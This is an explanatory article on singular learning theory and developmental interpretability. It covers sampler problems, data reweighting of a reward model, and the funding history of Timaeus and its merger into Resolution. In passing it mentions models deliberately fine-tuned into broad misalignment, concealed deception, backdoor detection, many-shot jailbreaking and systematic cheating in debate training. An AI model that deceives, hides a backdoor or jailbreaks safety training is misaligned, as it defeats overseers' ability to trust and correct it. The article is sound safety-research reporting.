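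Ji and colleagues also found that the usual sampler, SGLD, moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. Its samples therefore came from a much wider region than the neighbourhood of the trained network. A stronger pull back to the starting point kept the predictions intact, but then the samples reflected little except the pull. The finding comes from one model on one artificial task, but most of the LLC and susceptibility results also rely on SGLD, so the problem could be widespread.

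### Choosing data to shape a network

If researchers can calculate how a network would respond to different data, they can also choose data to get the response they want. A related method estimates how much each training example contributes to a model's behaviour. Older versions invert a matrix of second derivatives, which doesn't work properly in a singular landscape. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) replaces the inversion with a covariance, which researchers can estimate at any checkpoint, though the sampling takes a lot of compute.

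*Patterning* (2026) moves from measuring how networks develop to shaping it. In a small language model, reweighting the training data sped up or delayed the formation of the induction circuit. A second experiment trained transformers to classify strings of brackets. Two algorithms could classify the training data perfectly. One checked that the brackets nested correctly, and the other checked only that there were equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. They disagree on a string such as ")(", which has equal numbers but does not nest. The researchers could influence which algorithm the network learned by changing the data. This is a small, harmless version of the problem that worries Hoogland, in which two networks behave identically in training but differently afterwards.

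In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) tried this on a realistic reward model with 9 billion parameters. A reward model scores answers so that developers can train a chatbot to give better ones. Reward models often prefer long, heavily formatted answers even when those answers are wrong. The test, RM-Bench, has an Easy part in which the correct answer has the richer style, a Normal part in which the styles match, and a Hard part in which the wrong answer has the richer style.

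They calculated how each of 74,508 training pairs affected the loss on each part, then looked for the smallest reweighting that would raise the Easy loss and lower the Hard loss. They retrained the model on the reweighted data. One version set a single target for each part, and another set separate targets for five subject areas. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, averaged over five runs, and includes a second benchmark, RewardBench 2, as a check.

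| Test | Original data | Three targets | Fifteen targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.6 | 73.6 | 82.0 |
| Normal | 70.6 | 69.1 | 71.2 |
| Hard | 42.4 | 56.6 | 52.6 |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4 | 76.0 | 73.1 |

With three targets, the gap between Easy and Hard fell from 45 points to 17. The model relied less on style, but the Normal score shows that it did not get better at judging content. Its Hard score rose 36 points for chat but hardly rose for code. The researchers chose their settings by looking at both benchmarks, so neither is a fully independent test.

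The reweighting had a serious side effect. Accuracy fell from 96 to 52 per cent on the Easy version of safety questions that the model should answer. The researchers traced much of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which the worse answer was a short refusal and the better one was at least twice as long. The reweighting had nearly discarded many of these pairs. Restoring their normal weight recovered about two-thirds of the lost accuracy without reducing the gain on Hard. With fifteen targets, the side effect almost disappeared, but the RewardBench 2 score fell further. Being able to find the cause in the data is an advantage of the method.

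The method requires a lot of computation, though. Calculating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on high-end graphics processors, while a rival method that needs no retraining had gained up to 13.2 points on Hard with another reward model. The weights transferred to other sizes of the same model, raising Hard scores by 16.0 points at 2 billion parameters and 13.6 at 27 billion, so developers might calculate them once on a small model. On Llama 3.1 8B, which belongs to a different model family, the gain was only 2.8 points.

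This is the closest the work has come to Hoogland's goal of preventing an unwanted trait, but the procedure differs from the one in the interview. Wang and colleagues examined a finished model, corrected its data and retrained it, rather than watching the bias form or intervening at a transition. They also knew which bias to look for and had a benchmark that measured it, and nobody has a comparable benchmark for concealed deception. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for safety, describes developmental interpretability as mainly an effort to understand how behaviour arises, and treats forecasting and controlling behaviour as a separate topic.

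No result so far has used SLT or developmental interpretability to catch or prevent a dangerous trait in a frontier model. There is some evidence that a dangerous trait can form quickly. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) recounts that Turner and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models from several families so that they became broadly misaligned, and found that the models learned the internal direction responsible for the misalignment within a narrow window of training steps. But Turner's team had caused the misalignment on purpose and could compare the models before and after. A developer watching a frontier model would have to recognise deception as it formed, without knowing in advance what it looks like inside that model.

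## Founding Timaeus after a fellowship, and joining Resolution

When Hoogland and colleagues began planning Timaeus, they had a theory and a draft agenda but no research money. In the summer of 2023 they posted a funding request on Manifund, a website where donors publicly back projects. Manifund also gives experts, whom it calls regrantors, their own budgets to hand out.

### A six-month test

The team asked for money for a six-month research project. They promised to finish studying phase transitions in Anthropic's toy model of superposition, then to do the same for induction heads. They would also look for transitions in other models with known circuits, examine the network at each transition, and compare the results with what interpretability researchers had found in the fully trained models. By the end they should know whether developmental interpretability "has legs".

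Elsewhere in the proposal they sounded surer of the answer. They expected to confirm within six months that the programme was viable. They also expected it to produce new alignment techniques within two years and to become one of the main branches of technical alignment research. Optimism is normal in a grant application, but these applicants would also later judge the result themselves.

According to Manifund's *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)*, the regrantor Rachel Weinberg offered 10 per cent matching to encourage others, Hubinger took up the offer, and the project soon had its first $112,000. Ryan Kidd, co-director of MATS, added $20,000, and a contribution from Marcus Abramovitch brought the total to $143,200.

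In *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, Richardson (2025) called Hubinger's grant the ideal case for Manifund's scheme because a former mentor could act on private knowledge that ordinary donors lacked.

Kidd published a fuller explanation, writing that the research direction seemed promising and underexplored and that it would hopefully help predict and steer dangerous capabilities eventually. Hoogland had made a strong impression as a fellow, partly by engaging well with criticism. Larger funders were moving slowly, and Hoogland and Murfet needed more money within a week to hire another research assistant. One paper cost about $40,000, roughly a year of an assistant's time, so Kidd paid for half a paper and invited other regrantors to fund another half.

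Kidd also had doubts. Hoogland was relatively young to run a research organisation, Murfet was relatively new to AI safety, and Kidd did not fully grasp the research even after reading several of their posts and watching their talks. Kidd was still willing to risk $20,000.

Adam Gleave of the research organisation FAR.AI, who backed a later request, also did not know SLT well enough to judge whether the approach was tractable. Richardson had only a "shallow understanding" of the agenda and gave weight to endorsements from Kosoy and Wentworth. The endorsements also overlapped, since Kidd cited Hubinger's, and Hubinger was an adviser to Timaeus. These funders were mainly betting on people, which was reasonable for a small first grant but makes their support weak evidence about the science.

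### The founding team

Timaeus went public in late October 2023 with a core team of four. Hoogland was executive director and Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, was research director. Stan van Wingerden, who ran operations and finances, had the same Amsterdam physics degree as Hoogland and had been chief technology officer of an algorithmic trading firm. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, a doctoral student at University College London, handled strategy and outreach. The name comes from the dialogue in which Plato matches the elements to regular solids. The founders noted that Plato's theory is wrong but liked his faith in mathematics as a way to understand nature.

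Murfet, an established mathematician who had published dozens of papers in algebraic geometry, mathematical physics and related fields, first proposed applying SLT to alignment. Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel then introduced the theory to alignment researchers on LessWrong, and Hoogland helped build an organisation around Murfet's idea. In late 2024 Hoogland told Filan, in *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*, that Murfet and his students concentrated on theory, while Timaeus worked on applying it to larger models and explaining it to other researchers.

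### The reasons for an unusual bet

Few people worked on this in 2023, and few do now. Shallow Review's *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability* estimates that the area has 10 to 50 full-time staff. In early 2026 Hoogland told Hsu that AI safety had perhaps 1,000 to 2,000 full-time researchers, so this area would account for at most 5 per cent of them. Hoogland also chose the area because, as a physicist, he had an advantage there.

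A few extra people can make a large difference in a small area, but the team claimed more than that in their proposal, writing that the agenda and its impact "would not exist without us". That was probably true of the work on SLT but not of studying networks as they train, which Saphra had already proposed. Gleave noted that by 2024 EleutherAI's interpretability team was pursuing its own version, though he gave Timaeus some credit for popularising the approach.

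People may also neglect an idea because it is unpromising. Gleave had seen elegant theories of neural networks explain little in practice. One was the neural tangent kernel, which approximates a very wide network with a much simpler linear model. He therefore wanted more evidence than usual before believing in SLT. Kidd gave the best reply to this kind of doubt when funding another programme, PIBBSS, arguing that some basic research is unlikely to succeed but could be critical if alignment turns out to be much harder than expected. That is a good reason for the field to fund several such projects, but it does not help anyone choose between them.

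Hoogland uses the history of the steam engine to argue that success would matter greatly. In Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, and again with Hsu, he argued that engineers first improved engines by tinkering but later needed a scientific understanding of them to make further progress and prevent disasters. He expects AI to follow the same course, because trial and error becomes more expensive as systems grow. The analogy is a fair argument for theory in general, but it gives no reason to think that SLT will do for AI what thermodynamics did for engines rather than become another neural tangent kernel.

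The first test was cheap, at less than a thousandth of the grant that Resolution later received. Part of the evidence was also nearly ready, since two of the papers in Timaeus's first progress report were mostly or entirely complete before the October launch. But a cheap test is only useful if a bad result would lead people to stop, and stopping gets harder once they have built an organisation. Timaeus announced itself, hired assistants and planned to raise between $1 million and $5 million before the six months were over.

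The founders had also published a list of ways the agenda could fail, which made it easier to criticise. However, they did not specify how rare transitions would have to be before they gave up. In Timaeus' 2024 funding request, *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, they declared that they had established the agenda's viability. With no threshold set in advance, they could treat the lack of sharp transitions in larger models as a refinement of the hypothesis rather than a partial failure. Gleave trusted Timaeus to recognise a dead end and move on, which is again a judgement about people.

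### Founding early

Hoogland became an executive director within a year of starting at MATS. Kidd has noted that many fellows want to found organisations, but that most have no entrepreneurial experience and know few suitable co-founders. Hoogland and van Wingerden already had business experience.

Marius Hobbhahn, who shared an office with Hoogland during the fellowship, later founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming. On his MATS profile page, Hobbhahn says that founders have to know and trust each other, and that the fellowship let people get to know each other's work without committing to anything. He thinks Apollo almost certainly would not have happened without the fellowship.

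The fellowship's clearest contribution to Timaeus was its backers. Kidd told Jacob Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, that founders lack the standard path to funding that researchers have. MATS alumni do well partly because leading researchers vouch for them, and large funders then often provide three to six months of seed money. Timaeus followed much the same path, with seed money from Manifund's regrantors.

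Hoogland told Richardson that the first grant let the team start months earlier, and was "pretty sure" that its public endorsements helped win later money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Richardson thought the later money would probably have come anyway, in which case Manifund mainly helped Timaeus start sooner.

It is much harder to tell how often founding early works. MATS names two organisations founded by alumni from Hoogland's cohort of 58, Apollo and Timaeus, as notable successes. Both did well. According to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026), Apollo grew from eight people to around forty, although it had raised $2 million before Manifund's regrantors contributed. But two successes don't give a success rate, which would require counting all the fellows who tried, including those whose organisations closed.

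Money was plentiful in the summer of 2022, and funders backed many projects to train and recruit people for AI safety. Kidd believes MATS is one of the few that survived, which suggests that failure is common. However, this is only Kidd's impression, and it concerns training programmes more than research organisations.

Kidd still wants more people to found organisations. In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Kidd argued that a good founder multiplies other people's work by recruiting and training them, but that the field gives researchers more status and pay. Kidd warned that the post contained "a lot of hot takes" and disclosed a conflict of interest as a founder.

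A critic in the comments agreed that more people should start organisations but thought the arguments were weak. The critic wrote that young people urged to found something in AI safety will, by default, end up selling training environments to the big AI companies. The critic preferred founders who had developed their own view of the field's problems, through public writing or a substantial period of mentorship. Another commenter thought multiplier effects were easy to overestimate, because recruits tend to drift towards easier problems that do not matter.

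Hoogland had done some public writing and had worked with a mentor, so he partly met the critic's standard. He also had a senior scientist with a research agenda, an experienced co-founder and a former mentor with money to give. Few people leaving a fellowship have all of these, so Timaeus's success is weak evidence that they should start an organization too.

### Money and staff

By February 2024 Timaeus had six staff and enough money to last until October. It paid well below the usual rates in AI safety research, and expected to lose excellent researchers eventually as a result. It most lacked senior people who could set a direction and lead projects. When they launched Timaeus, the founders had described the same shortage across the field, and hoped to ease it by bringing in established scientists through conferences, joint projects and a university course.

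The table lists some of the main grants. Most of the entries come from Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026). Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is one of the field's two largest philanthropic funders.

| Year | Funder | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Manifund regrantors | $143,200 |
| 2023 | SFF | $455,000 |
| 2024 | Donors through Manifund | $80,680 |
| 2025 | Coefficient Giving | $3.5 million in two grants |
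| 2026 | Coefficient Giving, to Resolution | $108 million, plus up to $52 million |

Timaeus grew about a year later than its founders had hoped. They had aimed to raise at least $1 million in the second quarter of 2024, but when they made their funding request that year, they had raised $800,000 since October 2023. They asked for another $670,000 and received 12 per cent of it through Manifund, though other funders kept the organisation going.

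In August 2026 Hoogland reported what had become of the four projects in that request:

- Timaeus did not build its planned detector for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. Someone else completed a similar project using Bayesian influence functions.
- It never did the project on many-shot jailbreaking, in which a long prompt full of examples overcomes a model's safety training.
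- It worked on telling models that had memorised a benchmark from those that had learned the skill, but did not publish the main project. Other researchers had independently taken up some of the key ideas, and some of the rest went into *Compressibility Measures Complexity*.
- A project on simplicity and deceptive alignment led to *You Are What You Eat* and *Patterning*.

Hoogland attributed the changes to a funding shortfall and to priorities that shifted during the research. Such changes are common in exploratory research, but the 2024 plan was a poor predictor of the group's work.

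### Could the research make AI more dangerous?

A better understanding of how networks learn may help people build more capable ones, a risk the team raised in their first proposal. They thought the risk was quite low for the next year but were less confident about the longer term. They would not describe how they thought the research might increase capabilities, but promised a confidential assessment. At the launch they added that they were consulting other alignment researchers, and by 2024 they were promising to assess the risk of each project separately. Keeping an assessment confidential avoids publicising dangerous ideas but prevents outsiders from checking its conclusion.

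The founders also worried that drawing more scientists into alignment could speed up AI. They reasoned that scientists were already becoming interested as the risks grew more visible, so the open questions were when those scientists would start to contribute and what they would work on. This is a reasonable defence of outreach, but it does not address the risk from the research itself.

Hoogland defended the research by telling Hsu that he thinks better understanding, at the margin, helps safety more than it helps capabilities, because it gives people more control over their systems. Hsu pointed out that the steam-engine argument works just as well for someone who cares only about capabilities. Hoogland himself had mentioned the worrying precedent of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Safety researchers developed the method,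 and it helped make modern chatbots possible. Many in the field now regret it because they think it advanced capabilities more than safety.

Timaeus's newer methods could have the same problem. A developer who can choose data to remove a bias might also choose data to teach a skill faster. Hoogland's judgement about the balance could still be right, but nobody has measured it.

### From Timaeus to Resolution

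Murfet eventually gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics to direct research at Timaeus. In June 2026 he, Hoogland, van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi of Timaeus founded a nonprofit called Sequent with Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, and two members of its alignment team, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau. Two weeks later they renamed it Resolution, because a friend had recently launched a start-up called Sequent. The new name refers partly to the resolution of singularities, a way of rewriting a singular shape in a smooth form that is easier to analyse.

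In their launch post, the founders of Resolution acknowledged that no existing theory nonprofit had yet affected how deep learning works at frontier scale. Timaeus was one of those nonprofits. The founders thought that superintelligence might arrive within a few years and that small groups would struggle to have an effect in time. A large organisation could pay for the engineers and computing needed to automate much of the research, and for the security that AI companies may demand before sharing their best models.

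They also wanted researchers with different theories to work side by side, because groups that exchange ideas only every six months will do so only a few times before superintelligence arrives. Hoogland gave Hsu an example based on Irving's work on debate, a training method in which two AI systems argue for and against a claim. Theorists might prove that honest answers win at equilibrium, where neither system can do better by changing its strategy. Real training never quite reaches equilibrium, so learning theory would have to estimate how far away it stopped and whether the remaining gap is random noise or systematic cheating. The founders believe SLT can help show when to intervene in training, but not what behaviour to aim for.

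Resolution aims to employ 40 to 80 people within two years. Its research directors will have substantial autonomy over their areas and will report to Irving. The founders decided against joining an AI company because they might need to warn the public loudly if alignment proves too difficult. They also think most safety research inside the companies has narrowed to too few approaches.

By August 2026, Resolution had a grant of $160 million from Coefficient Giving, confirmed six weeks after the two organisations first spoke. The base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on successful hiring and on how much computing the work needs. Resolution pays well above nonprofit norms, unlike Timaeus in 2024. Coefficient Giving is its only funder for now.

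Manifund used the grant to calculate a return on its early support, as if Timaeus had been a start-up. It credited Timaeus with 20 per cent of the $160 million, or $32 million, and divided this by the $599,700 raised in 2023 to get a 53-fold return. That would turn Manifund's first grant into $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million its regrantors had given out in total. Counting only the $108 million base, the return falls to 36-fold and the stake to about $5.2 million, so the programme would only break even. Both figures measure how much money later funders put in. A higher valuation makes a company's early investors richer, but a larger grant to a nonprofit is a cost that research still has to justify. Manifund was also raising money for its next round of regranting, so it had a reason to present the case favourably.

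Timaeus began under a fiscal sponsor, Ashgro, which handles money and administration for projects without their own legal status. In August 2026 Hoogland wrote that Timaeus "has now merged into Resolution".

Resolution's founders conceded that it could make things harder for newcomers. It will compete for experienced researchers who can help found organisations, who are already in short supply, and it has no current plans to hire people who still need substantial mentorship. The founders asked for ideas on how the field could create postdoc-like positions for young researchers with their own agendas, and they plan to pass on a small part of the grant to outside research and shared services. Hoogland was an early-career researcher with a mentor in 2023, so Resolution might not have hired him then.
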